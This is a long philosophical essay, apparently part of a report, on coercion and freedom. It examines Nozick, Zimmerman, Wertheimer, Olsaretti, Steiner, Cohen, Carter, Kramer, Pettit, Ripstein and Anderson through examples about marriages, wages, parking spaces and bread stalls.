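In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), his defence of a minimal state, Nozick asked more generally whether people act voluntarily when others have left them few options. He granted that other people's actions limit what a person can do. He claimed that whether this makes the person's choice non-voluntary depends on whether those others had a right to act as they did.

Nozick's main example is a group of 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry. All the women rank the men in the same order, and all the men rank the women in the same order. The first man and the first woman marry each other. The second man and woman would each have preferred one of the first couple, but they marry each other because that couple is no longer available. Each person in the first couple had 26 possible partners, each in the second had 25, and the number falls by one each time until the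 last man and woman can only marry each other or stay single. Each of them would have preferred any of the other 25. Nozick says they still marry voluntarily, because everyone ahead of them had a right to marry the person they chose.

In this report's terms, the earlier couples constrained the last two without coercing them. Nozick applies the same reasoning to a worker, Z, who must work or starve because nothing persons A to Y have done gives him a better option. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, quotes Nozick's conclusion that Z "does choose to work voluntarily" if A to Y acted voluntarily and within their rights.

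The marriage example is persuasive, but it differs from the worker's case in ways that may explain why. Nobody has a right to marry an unwilling person, so it is easy to agree that the first 25 couples wronged no one. Whether factory owners hold their property by right, however, is part of what people dispute when they argue about wages. The last couple's alternative to marrying was also staying single, which is tolerable for many people, while the worker's alternative was starving. A reader may think the couple married voluntarily because they could have lived reasonably well apart, whatever rights the others had.

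Suppose the 25th man had broken a promise to marry the last woman. She can still only marry the last man or stay single, as before. By Nozick's criterion her marriage now looks non-voluntary, because someone who limited her options had no right to do so. The broken promise gives her a complaint against the 25th man, but it is hard to see how it changes whether she chose her husband freely.

### The justly imprisoned man

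G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, raised a similar difficulty about a justly imprisoned criminal. The state has a right to hold him, so on Nozick's view nobody forces him to stay in prison. That seems absurd, since he is locked in whether or not he deserves it.

A defender of Nozick might answer that the criterion applies only to people choosing between options, and the prisoner has no choice to make. But suppose the warden unlocks the door and posts a guard who will shoot anyone who leaves. The prisoner can now choose between staying and running. If the guard is acting within his rights, Nozick's criterion implies that the prisoner stays voluntarily, which is hardly more plausible than saying he stayed voluntarily when the door was locked.

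The criterion also creates a problem for a common defense of capitalism, which holds that private property and free markets are just because nobody in them is forced to do anything. If people are forced only when someone violates their rights, we can't say that nobody forces a worker to work until we know that owners have a right to exclude him from their property. The claim that the system is free then depends on the system being just, so it can't be a reason for believing that the system is just. The objection resembles Hale's complaint about defining coercion by moral duty, and it has the same limit, since Nozick could try to establish property rights on some other ground.

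Zimmerman adds that socialists and defenders of laissez-faire both thought they were arguing about freedom. If Nozick were right, they had been arguing about rights, and once they had settled that question, nobody would care whether the wage bargain was called coercive. Zimmerman also finds it curious that Nozick relied only on rights in 1974, since he had allowed in his 1969 essay that one can recognise some threats, such as a highwayman's, without considering rights.

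### Zimmerman's two employers

Zimmerman wanted an account of coercion that made no use of prior rights. He thought moralised accounts, which rely on such rights, misidentified why coercion is wrong. If the slave owner coerces because he has a duty not to beat the slave, then his proposal is wrong because of the broken duty. Zimmerman thought coercion was wrong because it undermines freedom, either by forcing on people a choice they strongly want not to face or by using their preferences merely as a means. He also borrowed a counterexample from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor threatens to stop giving money to a college unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give, and admitting more women may be just, yet his threat is coercive.

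The pressure also has to be strong enough. Zimmerman writes the condition as u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n, where A is doing what the coercer wants, T is the threatened consequence, u is how good each outcome is for the victim, and n is a positive threshold. For "your money or your life" the difference is very large. For "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" it is probably negative, so someone who pays hasn't acted under coercion. Zimmerman doubts that anyone can fix n precisely, and he isn't sure whether a man who hands over $199 to keep ink off his $200 blazer has been coerced.

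Zimmerman's main innovation was to argue that some offers coerce. He imagines that employer A kidnaps a man and abandons him on an island where the jobs are much worse than on the mainland. The next day A offers him one of those jobs, which will keep him from starving. In a second version, employer B owns the only other factory on the island, where the jobs are just as bad. B sees the man's plight and makes the same proposal before A does. In both versions the man is better off with the proposal than without it, so both employers make an offer. Both also exploit him, but Zimmerman says that only A coerces him, because A took away the better position he would otherwise have been in.

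In general, an offer of work is coercive when the worker has a feasible alternative that he would strongly prefer to his situation before the offer, and the person making the offer prevents him from having it. The slave owner meets both conditions, since the slave could be free and the owner stops him from leaving. This gives the verdict Nozick wanted without a moral baseline. The owner would lose a lot of money by freeing the slave, but Zimmerman says that costs count against feasibility only when someone merely fails to provide the better alternative, not when he actively blocks it.

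Zimmerman applies the same test to monopolies. A man who secretly buys up all the penicillin and charges a patient an outrageous price coerces him. If an accident destroys all the other penicillin and the owner of the remaining supply charges the same price, he exploits the patient but doesn't coerce him. By this reasoning, Hayek's spring owner would coerce the settlers if he had blocked the other wells, but would exploit them without coercing them if the wells had dried up naturally. This is probably the best available account of the spring case, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a reasonable price.

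Zimmerman was less certain how much intention matters. He compared two prosecutors who charge a man with trafficking heroin and then let him plead guilty to possession if he informs on his accomplices. The first brings the trafficking charge because he believes he can prove it, and thinks of the bargain later. The second knows his case is weak and brings the charge to frighten the man into accepting the bargain. Only the second seems to coerce, although the man faces the same choice in both cases. Zimmerman could not say whether every coercive offer requires such an intention.

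Zimmerman reached only a conditional conclusion about wages in general. If early factory workers could have lived better in the countryside, and factory owners stopped them from returning while viable villages remained, then their wage bargain was coercive. Once the villages were gone, and while socialism was not yet workable, the same bargain might not have been coercive, at least compared with life outside capitalism. He left open whether any workable alternative existed in his own time.

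If competing employers all pay the same wage, removing one employer's offer leaves the worker with identical offers from the others, so no single offer seems to make a difference. Zimmerman therefore compares the worker's situation with one in which nobody makes offers of that type. He also requires that the owners do something to keep that alternative out of reach, and most of his examples are collective, such as breaking unions or lobbying for laws that weaken them.

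"Prevents" probably cannot distinguish coercive offers from other offers without some appeal to rights. An editor of the journal that published the article suggested two cases to Zimmerman. In one, P steals Q's car and offers to return it if Q does an unpleasant job. In the other, Q had stolen the car from P, who takes it back and makes the same offer. P removes Q from a preferred situation both times, but only the first offer is clearly coercive. Zimmerman admits that he isn't sure about the second.

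The penicillin cases have the same problem. The man who owns the last penicillin will presumably stop the patient from taking it, much as Hale's peanut seller can rely on the law to protect his peanuts. Zimmerman has to describe this as not giving the patient the drug rather than preventing him from having it, and the difference seems to depend on who owns the drug. Zimmerman faced the same problem with a steel plant in Youngstown, Ohio. After its owners decided to close it, workers and their supporters tried to buy it but could not raise the money in capital markets, even though the business had been judged viable in a study. Zimmerman did not decide whether lenders who refuse money prevent an alternative or merely fail to help, though the first step towards calling wage offers coercive is much easier if they prevent one.

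The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute about coercive offers as partly verbal. On its reading, employer A coerces the man by kidnapping him, then uses an offer to exploit the result. This reading keeps the link between coercion and threats. It also keeps most of Zimmerman's point, because judging the case still requires knowing how the man came to be on the beach.

### What people are owed and what they can accept

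Alan Wertheimer took the opposite approach in *Coercion* (1987), which draws on how American courts treat contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical procedures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test has two parts. The coercer must propose to make the other person worse off than that person ought to be, which often means violating a right, and the other person must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Both parts involve moral judgment. For example, a threatened beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet not excuse committing a murder.

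This account explains the slave's case easily, because nobody ought to be beaten, and it suits a court that has to decide whether to enforce a contract. But it also makes the answer depend on rights that people dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* considers a drowning swimmer and a passer-by who demands an exorbitant sum for an easy rescue. If the swimmer has a right to be saved, the passer-by is threatening her; otherwise, he is only offering help at a very high price. Hayek's spring raises the same question. Wertheimer also has trouble counting law enforcement as coercion, because a state that justly threatens thieves with prison doesn't seem to propose making them worse off than they ought to be. He accepted that different baselines suit different purposes. But according to the *Notes*, he would still use a moral one to decide when coercion is wrong and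 when it reduces the victim's responsibility, which are the questions people most often want answered.

In *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), Serena Olsaretti rejected Nozick's use of rights without trying to find a better baseline for coercion. She distinguished being free to do something from choosing it voluntarily. She argued that a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard and not simply by how much they dislike the other options.

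Two of her examples show the difference. In one, a woman lives in a city in a desert. Nobody stops her from leaving and she would like to go, but she would die in the desert, so she stays non-voluntarily. In the other, a woman lives in a city surrounded by an electrified fence. She is not free to leave, but the city has everything she could want and she has no wish to go, so she stays voluntarily. Whether each woman stays voluntarily depends on why she stays, and not only on how many options she has.

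Olsaretti's test avoids the absurdity about the prison, because a man who stays in his cell because the guard would shoot him stays non-voluntarily, even if his sentence is just. It also explains the doubt about Nozick's comparison between the last couple and the worker. The last man and woman marry voluntarily if single life is acceptable or if they would have married anyway. A worker who takes a terrible job because he would otherwise starve does not take it voluntarily, even if nobody has violated his rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsaretti's later book concludes that markets might leave people free and still undermine voluntariness, much as coercive threats do.

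Olsaretti's test does not require anyone to be to blame for a non-voluntary choice. A storm can leave a person without an acceptable alternative just as a kidnapper can, and so can thousands of people who each do something harmless. Even a kind or fair act can be part of such a choice. If the owner of Hayek's spring charged one coin a gallon, the settlers would still buy non-voluntarily, because they would otherwise die of thirst. They would have no reason to complain about the price, although they might still want another source of water.

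## Steiner, Cohen and Carter: whether one person's gain in freedom is another's loss, 1974–2003

Hale claimed that a law moving control of a factory from its owner to someone else only transfers constraint, but he offered no way to measure the total. In *Individual Liberty* (1975), the political philosopher Hillel Steiner argued more generally that the total amount of freedom in a group never changes, so whoever gains some takes it from someone else. If he is right, every gain in one person's options is a loss in another's, which is the premise the strong argument lacked in the case of the second bread stall.

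Steiner uses a negative idea of freedom, by which a person is free to do something if nobody else prevents it. He takes prevention literally, so someone who can still refuse a robber's demand is free to refuse it. Natural obstacles don't make a person unfree either. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, compares a road blocked by strikers with one blocked by a landslide. A driver can't get through in either case, but only the strikers make her unfree to do so.

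According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who define liberty negatively generally conclude that anyone who values it should want strong limits on the state. If Steiner is right, such limits cannot increase the total amount of liberty and can only change who has it.

### One parking space and two drivers

Steiner's argument starts from what a person needs in order to act. Every action happens somewhere, and most involve objects. *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006), a blog post on libertarian theories of freedom, sets out the reasoning, which in steps runs:

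1. If Anna is free to do something, she controls the place and the objects it requires, or would control them if she tried.
2. If she is not free to do it, she lacks that control.
3. If she lacks that control, somebody else has it.
4. So when other people are free to use a thing, Anna is unfree to use it.

Suppose Anna and Ben both drive to a street with one parking space. There are four combinations of parking and staying away, and all are possible except both parking.

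| Anna | Ben | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Parks | Parks | No |
| Parks | Stays away | Yes |
| Stays away | Parks | Yes |
| Stays away | Stays away | Yes |

Anna and Ben can't both park in the same space. If she drives off and he takes it, she loses exactly the freedom he gains.

The same reasoning works for any number of spaces. Huseynli gives the simplest formula for a person's overall freedom as F/(F+U), where F is the number of things the person is free to do and U is the number that other people prevent them from doing. If Anna controls six of ten spaces and Ben controls four, her score is 6/10 and his is 4/10. If Ben takes one of Anna's spaces, they both score 5/10. Each space adds to one person's F and to everybody else's U, so the scores always add up to 1.

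In *An Essay on Rights*, Steiner wrote, "We unavoidably restrict one another's freedom", in a passage quoted in a review reprinted in *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*. He treated this as the starting point for a theory of justice, not as a reason to conclude that nobody can object to other people's influence. If people can't avoid restricting each other, they still have to decide who may restrict whom.

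The abolition of slavery in the United States is a hard test for the claim. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* notes that abolition freed some 12 percent of the population, and that if anything could make a country freer, this surely would. On Steiner's view, the total amount of freedom stays the same, because the former slaves gained the control over their bodies that the slaveholders lost. He can still condemn slavery for how it distributed freedom. But if abolition leaves the total unchanged, we can learn very little from the total about whether people live in a free society.

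The last row of the table, where neither driver parks, is also a problem. Anna and Ben are both at home, so either would get the space by trying, and by step 1 both are free to park. When Anna parks, Ben loses this freedom and she keeps hers, so the total falls from two to one.

A defender of the constant total might reply that only the person who would have won a race for the space was ever free to park there. This keeps the total constant, but it implies that Ben is unfree to park in an empty street while Anna is asleep, because she would have beaten him there if she had set out.

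### Cohen's locked room

G. A. Cohen described a similar situation with more people in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a room with a locked door and a single key. Anyone who takes the key to the door can get out, but the door lets only one person through before it closes for good. If nobody tries to leave, each of the ten is free to go, because none of the others would get in the way.

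But they are not free to go together. Each person either stays or leaves, which makes 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, combinations. Only 11 of them are possible, the one in which nobody leaves and the ten in which exactly one person does. If the door were wide open, all 1,024 would be possible. Yet adding up individual freedoms gives ten people free to leave whether the door is wide open or not. The sum leaves out what Cohen called "collective unfreedom", in which each person can leave only on condition that the others don't use the same freedom.

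Defenders of capitalism sometimes argue that nobody forces workers to sell their labour, since some escape by opening small businesses. Cohen accepted that an individual worker might be free to escape this way, because some openings were still untaken. But there were far fewer openings than workers, so any one worker could count on finding one only because most of the others weren't looking.

If one of the ten takes the key and leaves, the other nine lose an option. The person who left may not have wanted that, and might have been glad if the door had stayed open. In the narrow sense, this person has coerced nobody. In Cohen's story a jailer designed the door, so the nine have someone to blame, but one person's action can remove other people's options without a jailer. If a street has enough customers for only one café, whoever opens it first removes that option for everyone else who was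 considering it.

The nine have still lost something real, though nobody intended the loss. It would be odd for them to complain that one person used a freedom they all had. They have a better complaint against anyone who could have provided a wider door and didn't.

### Acts and outcomes

Cases like these are confusing partly because "option" can mean an act or an outcome. Driving to the street is an act, and Ben can do it whether or not Anna is in the space. Ending up parked is an outcome, and it also depends on her. Anna's parking therefore takes very little from Ben if options are acts, but it takes away what he wanted if they are outcomes. Almost anything other people do can change the outcomes of a person's acts, so the claim that everyone limits everyone sounds more plausible when "options" means outcomes.

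The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because driving to the street also requires a clear road. It helps to ask how far a person's choice determines what happens. *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel 2021) measures freedom by the mutual information between players' strategies and their outcomes, which is roughly how much one could learn about the outcomes from the players' choices.

Suppose Ben is equally likely to try for the space or to stay at home. If Anna never parks there, his choice determines whether he parks there, and he gets one bit on the measure. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If Anna always gets there before him, he gets zero bits, because he never parks there whatever he chooses. If she gets there first half the time, he gets about 0.31 bits. He has the same two acts available in all three cases.

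### Carter's combinations and Kramer's amendments

The formula F/(F+U) requires counting actions, which is difficult. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm, works a pump, refills a water supply and poisons the people who drink from it, and asked whether he performs four actions or one. One can also divide any action into smaller ones without end. If every description or subdivision counted separately, everybody would have infinitely many freedoms.

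In *A Measure of Freedom*, Carter (1999) avoids this by dividing space and time into equal units and considering which units a person could occupy, or fill with the objects they move. The man at the pump makes one set of movements, however many ways there are to describe them. Schmidt (2013) explains in *Freedom and its Distribution* that someone in a 16-cubic-metre cell has more room to act than someone in an 8-cubic-metre cell of the same height, even though both cells contain infinitely many points. Nobody could do the full calculation for a real person, but the grid shows that the idea of an amount of freedom makes sense.

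Carter also counts only the consequences that a very well-informed person could foresee at the time, and adjusts for how likely they are. This excludes most of the effects of MacAskill and Mogensen's drive to the supermarket. So even if almost every act eventually changes someone's options, most of those remote effects don't affect anyone's freedom on Carter's measure.

Carter departs from Steiner mainly by counting combinations of actions instead of single actions. Schmidt illustrates why with a person who can do *a*, *b* or *c* today and *d*, *e* or *f* tomorrow. If *d* is possible only after *a*, *e* only after *b*, and *f* only after *c*, the person has three possible combinations over the two days. If any of today's actions can precede any of tomorrow's, the person has nine and is much freer. Counting single actions gives six in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

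A threat that doesn't physically stop anyone can also reduce freedom by removing a combination of options. In Schmidt's example, a woman will be punished if she leaves her house. She can leave, and she can avoid punishment, but she can't do both. Anna's threat about the fence works the same way. So does a price rise, which stops Ben from having both a loaf and the 7 coins he would have had left at the old price.

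Once we count combinations, the total can change even if every object always has exactly one owner. Suppose Anna has a boat and Ben has a pair of oars, and each object is either in use or not, which gives four combinations. Anna can bring about two of them, because she can use the boat or leave it but has no oars. Ben can also bring about two. Each scores 2/4, so the total is 1. If Ben gives Anna the oars, she can bring about all four combinations and he can bring about only one, using neither object. Their scores are now 4/4 and 1/4, and the total rises to 1.25.

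The example undermines the claim that one person's gain in freedom must be matched by an equal loss for someone else. It doesn't follow that Ben ought to hand over his oars. Schmidt argues that societies should not simply maximise freedom, and the example helps to show why, since total freedom rose while Ben was left without oars.

Matthew Kramer's *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) shares Carter's ambition. According to the University of Cambridge, it mainly aims to show that one can measure each person's overall freedom and each society's aggregate freedom. Kramer changes Carter's account in two ways that matter here.

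One change is that Kramer makes freedom depend on ability. *You have every right to get angry*, a 2004 review of his book in Times Higher Education, quotes his definitions. A person is free to do something if and only if they are able to do it. They are unfree to do it if other people's actions, or readiness to act, prevent them from doing something they could otherwise do. Someone stopped only by nature is unable to act, but neither free nor unfree to do so. Huseynli prefers a two-valued view, which Carter and Steiner defended against Kramer in 2022. On that view, people are free to do anything that others don't prevent, even if they can't do it.

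The two-valued view oddly implies that everyone is free to fly to the star Alpha Centauri, and to endless other places, because nobody prevents them. To keep the total amount of freedom finite, Carter and Steiner count only actions within territories where some authority can enforce its rules. Huseynli would include any place where at least one person can prevent another from acting, which for now excludes Jupiter. These restrictions are reasonable, but they make the amount of freedom people have depend partly on where the person measuring it draws the boundary.

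Kramer also gives some freedoms more weight than others, objecting that Carter's count leaves out variety. In Schmidt's version of the objection, one person can cycle to a swimming pool by either of two routes. Another can cycle to the pool by one route, or to a leisure centre to play a laser game. Each has two combinations, but the second person seems to have more freedom. Kramer concludes that a measure of freedom must reflect how valuable the options are. Schmidt also favours some weighting by value, but he shows that one can deal with this case by splitting time into short segments and adding up the combinations in each. If both people can do one further thing afterwards, the first person scores 3 and the second scores 4.

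Weighting options by their value makes it even less likely that total freedom stays constant. If Anna has five umbrellas and gives one to Ben, who has none, the options he gains are probably worth more than those she loses.

### A locked shed and a new invention

Steiner states in step 3 of his argument that if one person lacks control of a thing, somebody else has it. Suppose Ben keeps his tools in a shed and doesn't let Anna in. One night she fits a lock to the door and melts down the only key, and nobody can break in. Ben has lost the use of the shed and nobody else has gained it.

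Anna's control of the shed ended when she destroyed the key, and since then she has had no more say over it than anyone else. Steiner might say that she now controls the shed, since her lock is keeping people out, but she can't open it either.

The two-valued view offers a better reply. Ben used to keep Anna out, so she was unfree to enter. If he has now given up on the shed, only her own act keeps her out, and people don't make themselves unfree. She therefore counts as free to enter. Ben has lost one freedom and she has gained one, so the total is the same. But this reply implies that Anna has gained the freedom to enter a shed that nobody can enter. Kramer would call her merely unable to enter, which is the more natural description. On his account, Ben's loss has no matching gain, so the total falls.

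An invention raises the opposite problem, because it seems to give people new options without taking any away. Suppose ten villagers each control one plot of land. Then someone invents the bicycle, everyone gets one, and they can all ride to the next town.

Steiner answered this kind of example in a passage from the early 1980s that Schmidt quotes. He said that measuring liberty by how much people can do "confuses liberty with ability". People in advanced societies can do many more things without restraint, but there are also many more things they could do if others didn't restrain them. In the village, each person can now ride one bicycle and is unfree to ride the other nine. Each villager controlled one plot out of ten before the invention and now controls two things out of twenty, so each person's score is still 1/10.

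The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the sum of people's *shares* stays constant, because shares of anything add up to one. If everybody's harvest doubles, each villager still has a tenth of the grain but twice as much to eat. Nor has any villager lost the ability to ride a neighbour's bicycle, because there were no bicycles last year.

Some inventions involve no new objects, such as a better knot that everyone can tie with the rope they already have. On the two-valued view, people were free to tie it before anyone had thought of it, because nobody was preventing them. Its discovery therefore adds nothing to their freedom and is consistent with a constant total. But then the total doesn't measure what people are able to do, so it can't show whether their option sets have grown.

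Steiner's claim therefore holds in a limited form. When several people could use the same place or object but only one can use it at a time, whoever uses it excludes the others, and dividing it differently doesn't create more of it. This is important for land and parking spaces, but it doesn't follow that people's options as a whole stay constant. They can shrink for everyone, as with the shed, or grow for everyone, as with the knot.

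### Does altering options always reduce someone's?

On close inspection, many alterations do take an option from somebody. Whenever Anna moves in a crowd, she fills some of the units on Carter's grid, and the people beside her can no longer occupy them. This comes close to supporting the strong argument, at least for physical acts. But she also leaves the units where she was standing, and her neighbours can now use those. If she takes the same step alone in a desert, nobody loses an option, because nobody else could have stood there at that moment.

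Therefore, not every action reduces other people's freedom. Some actions remove no one's options, and many others remove one option while adding another. In these mixed cases, whether a person's options have shrunk overall depends on how one counts and weighs them, as the disagreement between Carter and Kramer shows.

Schmidt would add a moral test before calling such a loss an unfreedom. On his account, others make a person unfree to do something only if someone could foreseeably have brought about a better distribution of freedom in which she was free to do it. If Anna takes the last parking space and there was no fairer way to allocate it, Ben is unable to park, but nobody has made him unfree. The test avoids the conclusion that every driver who takes a space makes others unfree, but it brings back the difficulty with moral baselines, because Anna and Ben may disagree about which distribution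 is better.

Even without settling that disagreement, one can often tell whether changing someone's options reduces them. Suppose the street has two equally good parking spaces, and Anna moves her car from one to the other while Ben is on his way. Ben can now park in the space she left but not in the one she took, so she has changed his options without reducing them. If she then leaves a trailer in the empty space, she reduces them, whatever her reason.

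## What coercion needs beyond a lost option: Pettit, Ripstein, Anderson and the dispute over borders, 1997–2012

If Anna leaves a trailer in a parking space, Ben can no longer park there, but hardly anyone would say she has coerced him into parking somewhere else. Nozick's explanation would have been that she made no threat. Three later philosophers explained it differently. Philip Pettit asked whether one person has unchecked power over another, Arthur Ripstein asked whether one person has interfered with what belongs to another, and Scott Anderson asked whether someone has used the kind of power that can enforce a demand.

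### Pettit on interference and domination

Pettit, who helped revive the republican tradition in political philosophy, describes three ways of interfering with an option in *On the People's Terms* (2012). Suppose Ben is deciding whether to buy a loaf. Anna can remove that option by locking the gate in front of the stall. She can replace it with a penalised version by threatening to slash his tyres if he buys bread, so that he can no longer buy a loaf and keep his tyres intact. She can also misrepresent it by telling him that fresh bread is mouldy. A bluff is also a misrepresentation. If Anna would never slash the tyres, Ben can still buy a loaf and keep them intact, so she has changed only what he believes about the option.

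Pettit doesn't count an offer that someone can refuse as interference, because it adds an option and leaves the old ones as they were. If Anna offers Ben a coin to go without bread, he can still buy the bread, or go without it and refuse the coin.

Pettit also distinguishes obstacles that impose one person's will on another from those that only reduce what someone can do. When Anna buys the last loaf or bids up the price, Ben can do less, as he could after a bad harvest, but she isn't trying to control what he does. Her threat about the fence is interference by replacement, because it replaces Ben's option of refusing to mend the fence with that of refusing and going without bread. The second stall and the loaf she leaves behind are not obstacles for Ben.

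In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit's deeper complaint is about power that its holder may never use. Suppose Anna owns the only bread stall and can refuse to serve anyone, for any reason. She likes Ben and sells him a loaf every day. He can buy as much bread as a customer in another town where the law makes stallholders serve everybody. But Ben gets bread only as long as Anna stays friendly, so he laughs at her jokes and doesn't complain when her goats eat his lettuces. Pettit would say that she dominates him, because she could interfere with his choices whenever she liked and nothing makes her take his interests into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the adolescent children of wealthy parents and prisoners in minimum-security facilities as people who may have many good options and still live under such power.

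Pettit objects to the alternative view that Ben is unfree only to the extent that Anna is likely to turn him away. On that view, Ben could make himself freer by flattering her. That seems wrong, since his need to flatter her is a sign of how much power she has.

Someone can also interfere without dominating. Ulysses' sailors keep him tied to the mast, but they do it on his instructions. Pettit thinks laws can be like this if citizens control the government that makes them.

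If unchecked power is enough for domination, then any group strong enough to overpower a person seems to dominate them, and the claim that everyone coerces everyone returns in a new form. Any dozen of Ben's neighbours could overpower him and take his bread. They may never want to, but Anna's goodwill did not save Ben from domination, so it is hard to see why theirs should.

Pettit replies that domination requires a capacity that is more or less ready to use. A musically gifted person who has never touched an instrument can't yet play one. Likewise, twelve neighbours who have never discussed robbing Ben would first have to agree on a plan and trust one another to carry it out. This is a good answer for strangers but less convincing for twelve friends who meet every week, since they would only need to change their minds. Pettit could accept that these friends dominate Ben if no law or rival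 group would stop them. That seems right, but it makes domination a matter of degree, depending on how easily people could organise and what would happen to them afterwards.

### Ripstein on means and context

The legal philosopher Ripstein, who draws on Kant in *Force and Freedom* (2009), starts from the idea that each person should be independent of other people's choices. People pursue their purposes with their means, which are their bodies, abilities and property. Anna wrongs Ben if she takes or damages his means, or uses them for a purpose he hasn't agreed to. She doesn't wrong him by changing the context in which he uses them, even if the change ruins his plans.

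In an earlier article, *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein imagines slipping into someone's house while the owner is out and taking a nap in the owner's bed. The intruder wears clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and damages nothing. The owner loses no option that matters to him, since he is out all afternoon, but the intruder still wrongs him by using his bed without permission. On this view, how severely an act constrains someone's options doesn't determine whether it violates his freedom.

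Most of the bread cases are permissible. The last loaf belongs to the baker until somebody buys it. After Anna buys it, Ben still has his 10 coins and may spend them however he likes, though no bread is left to buy. If she bids up the price, she changes only what his coins will buy. When she opens a second stall, the first stallholder loses customers, but he never owned them.

The fence case is more surprising. Anna threatens only to buy bread, which she is entitled to do, so Ripstein's account seems to imply that she doesn't violate Ben's freedom, though she would if she threatened to break his arm. Her proposal about the fence meets all of Nozick's conditions for coercion, so the two accounts disagree about one of the clearest cases of a threat. On Ripstein's account, someone who thinks Anna mistreats Ben would have to call it something else, such as exploitation.

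The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ripstein as using "coercion" more broadly than most philosophers. He follows Kant, who saw coercion as a hindrance to freedom but allowed people to use it against other hindrances. If Anna steals Ben's coins and a police officer takes them back by force, the officer coerces her, but he does so to undo her interference with Ben's means. The officer needs no further excuse, because she had no right to the freedom she has lost.

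This account is hardest to accept when someone's surroundings leave her nothing to use her means for. Suppose Dora owns only her clothes, and all the land belongs to people who tell her to leave. Nobody touches her or takes her clothes, so each owner seems to have changed only her context. But she can't sleep, bake bread or even stand still without somebody's permission.

Ripstein agrees that Dora isn't free, because she depends entirely on the owners' choices. Following Kant, he argues that a state may enforce private property only if it also supports those who can't support themselves and provides public roads, so that people can move about without an owner's permission. Dora therefore has a complaint against the state for enforcing property law without these protections, though she may have none against any particular owner. In this she resembles the nine people left in Cohen's locked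 room.

The reply deals with Dora's case, but only by conceding that a person's context can make her unfree when other people own all of it and she can do nothing without their permission. The concession is limited. Suppose the state gives Dora a road, an income and an oven, and she sets up as a baker, but nobody likes her bread. She can't earn a living with her oven, but on Ripstein's account nobody has wronged her. This is surely right, because otherwise the villagers would have a duty to buy her bread.

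### Anderson on the power to enforce

Most philosophers since Nozick have thought of coercion as pressure that a threat puts on a person's will by making some action less attractive. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that this pressure is only a common side effect. He defines coercion as using, or threatening to use, power that can determine what someone does or doesn't do even if that person refuses to cooperate.

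The clearest examples are killing, seriously injuring, shackling and locking up, because someone who can do these can stop another person from doing almost anything. Anderson takes the idea partly from J. R. Lucas, who wrote in 1966 about carrying out decisions "regardless of the recalcitrance of the bloody minded" and considered imprisonment the model of coercion. Nozick's conditions leave out handcuffs and prison walls, since a person in handcuffs isn't choosing to stay put. For Anderson, physical restraints are a central case, and threats work because people believe that something like restraint will follow. If the coercer can block nearly everything a person wants to do, that person has to comply before doing anything else.

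To show how much the pressure approach takes for granted, Anderson imagines Smith demanding $50 from Jones and threatening to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer if he refuses. Jones might be able to keep the car in a garage, disarm Smith, take revenge or call the police. It is also unclear why Smith would smash the car after Jones refused, since this would bring him trouble and no money. If Jones could protect himself easily and safely but paid anyway, Anderson thinks we could reasonably deny that Smith had coerced him. But under Nozick's conditions, Smith would have coerced Jones as long as Jones paid partly to save his car.

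The amount of pressure is also a poor guide to coercion in other cases. Anderson calls a city's fine for illegal parking coercive because the state can enforce it. Some private clubs fine their members far more, but a member who no longer cares about the club can leave and ignore the fine, while a driver who ignores the city will face larger penalties and eventually the police. On his view, the state also coerces most people in Western countries through its ban on opium, even though they feel no pressure and nobody could list the times the threat changed what they did. The law has kept opium out of their lives, so they never weigh the pleasure of smoking it against the risk of prison.

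Bluffs look like a problem for this approach, because a bluffer may have no power to enforce his threat. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, points out that a man with a good imitation handgun can probably rob people with it. His threat works because he can draw on the reputation of other coercers who have used their power in the past. In the later article, Anderson describes bluffers as free riders who benefit from other people's record of carrying out threats. If too many robbers carried imitations, people would stop handing over their wallets.

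In the bread cases, Anna doesn't coerce Ben by buying the last loaf or bidding up the price, because she isn't using power to control what he does. Whether she coerces him with her proposal about the fence depends on whether he can get food elsewhere, which the proposal leaves out. If there is another bakery down the road, Ben has to walk there if he refuses, and Anderson would probably consider this an inconvenience. If the stall is the only source of food, Anna can stop him from eating and so from doing everything else. Anderson accepts that someone with a monopoly on a crucial good such as food, water, housing or employment can have the power to coerce.

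Anderson also notes that control over goods usually depends on force in the background, since a hungry person could otherwise take them. This is close to Hale's view of property, but Anderson doesn't conclude that every seller coerces his customers. When many sellers compete, none has enough power over any one customer to coerce him. Hale called the pressure coercion however weak it was.

Anna could also coerce Ben without asking him for anything. If she bought all the food in the village every day to drive him out, she would be disabling him directly, much as a jailer does. An account based on threats would not cover this case unless she also told him what to do.

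Blackmail is a harder case for Anderson. A blackmailer can damage his victim's reputation or marriage but usually can't stop the victim from going about his life, yet most people would say that he coerces the victim into paying. Anderson replies that it depends on the secret. If the victim is gay, or has ancestors whom his neighbours despise, exposure might endanger him or shut him out of society, and the blackmailer's power is much like the power to imprison. If the secret is the victim's own misconduct, the victim has made himself vulnerable to the blackmailer, and Anderson thinks we need not treat the case in the same way.

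This reply isn't fully convincing. Suppose an accountant stole from a client ten years ago, and a colleague who knows about it makes him hand over half his salary every month by threatening to expose him. The accountant is to blame for being vulnerable, but that doesn't make the demand any easier to refuse. We can naturally say both that he deserves little sympathy and that his colleague coerces him. Asking whether a victim is at fault also brings in a moral judgment, although Anderson wants an account that can identify the central cases without one. Anderson could instead ask only how badly exposure would disable the accountant. If it meant prison, the colleague would be threatening him with the state's power to enforce its laws, which is one of the clearest examples of the relevant kind of power.

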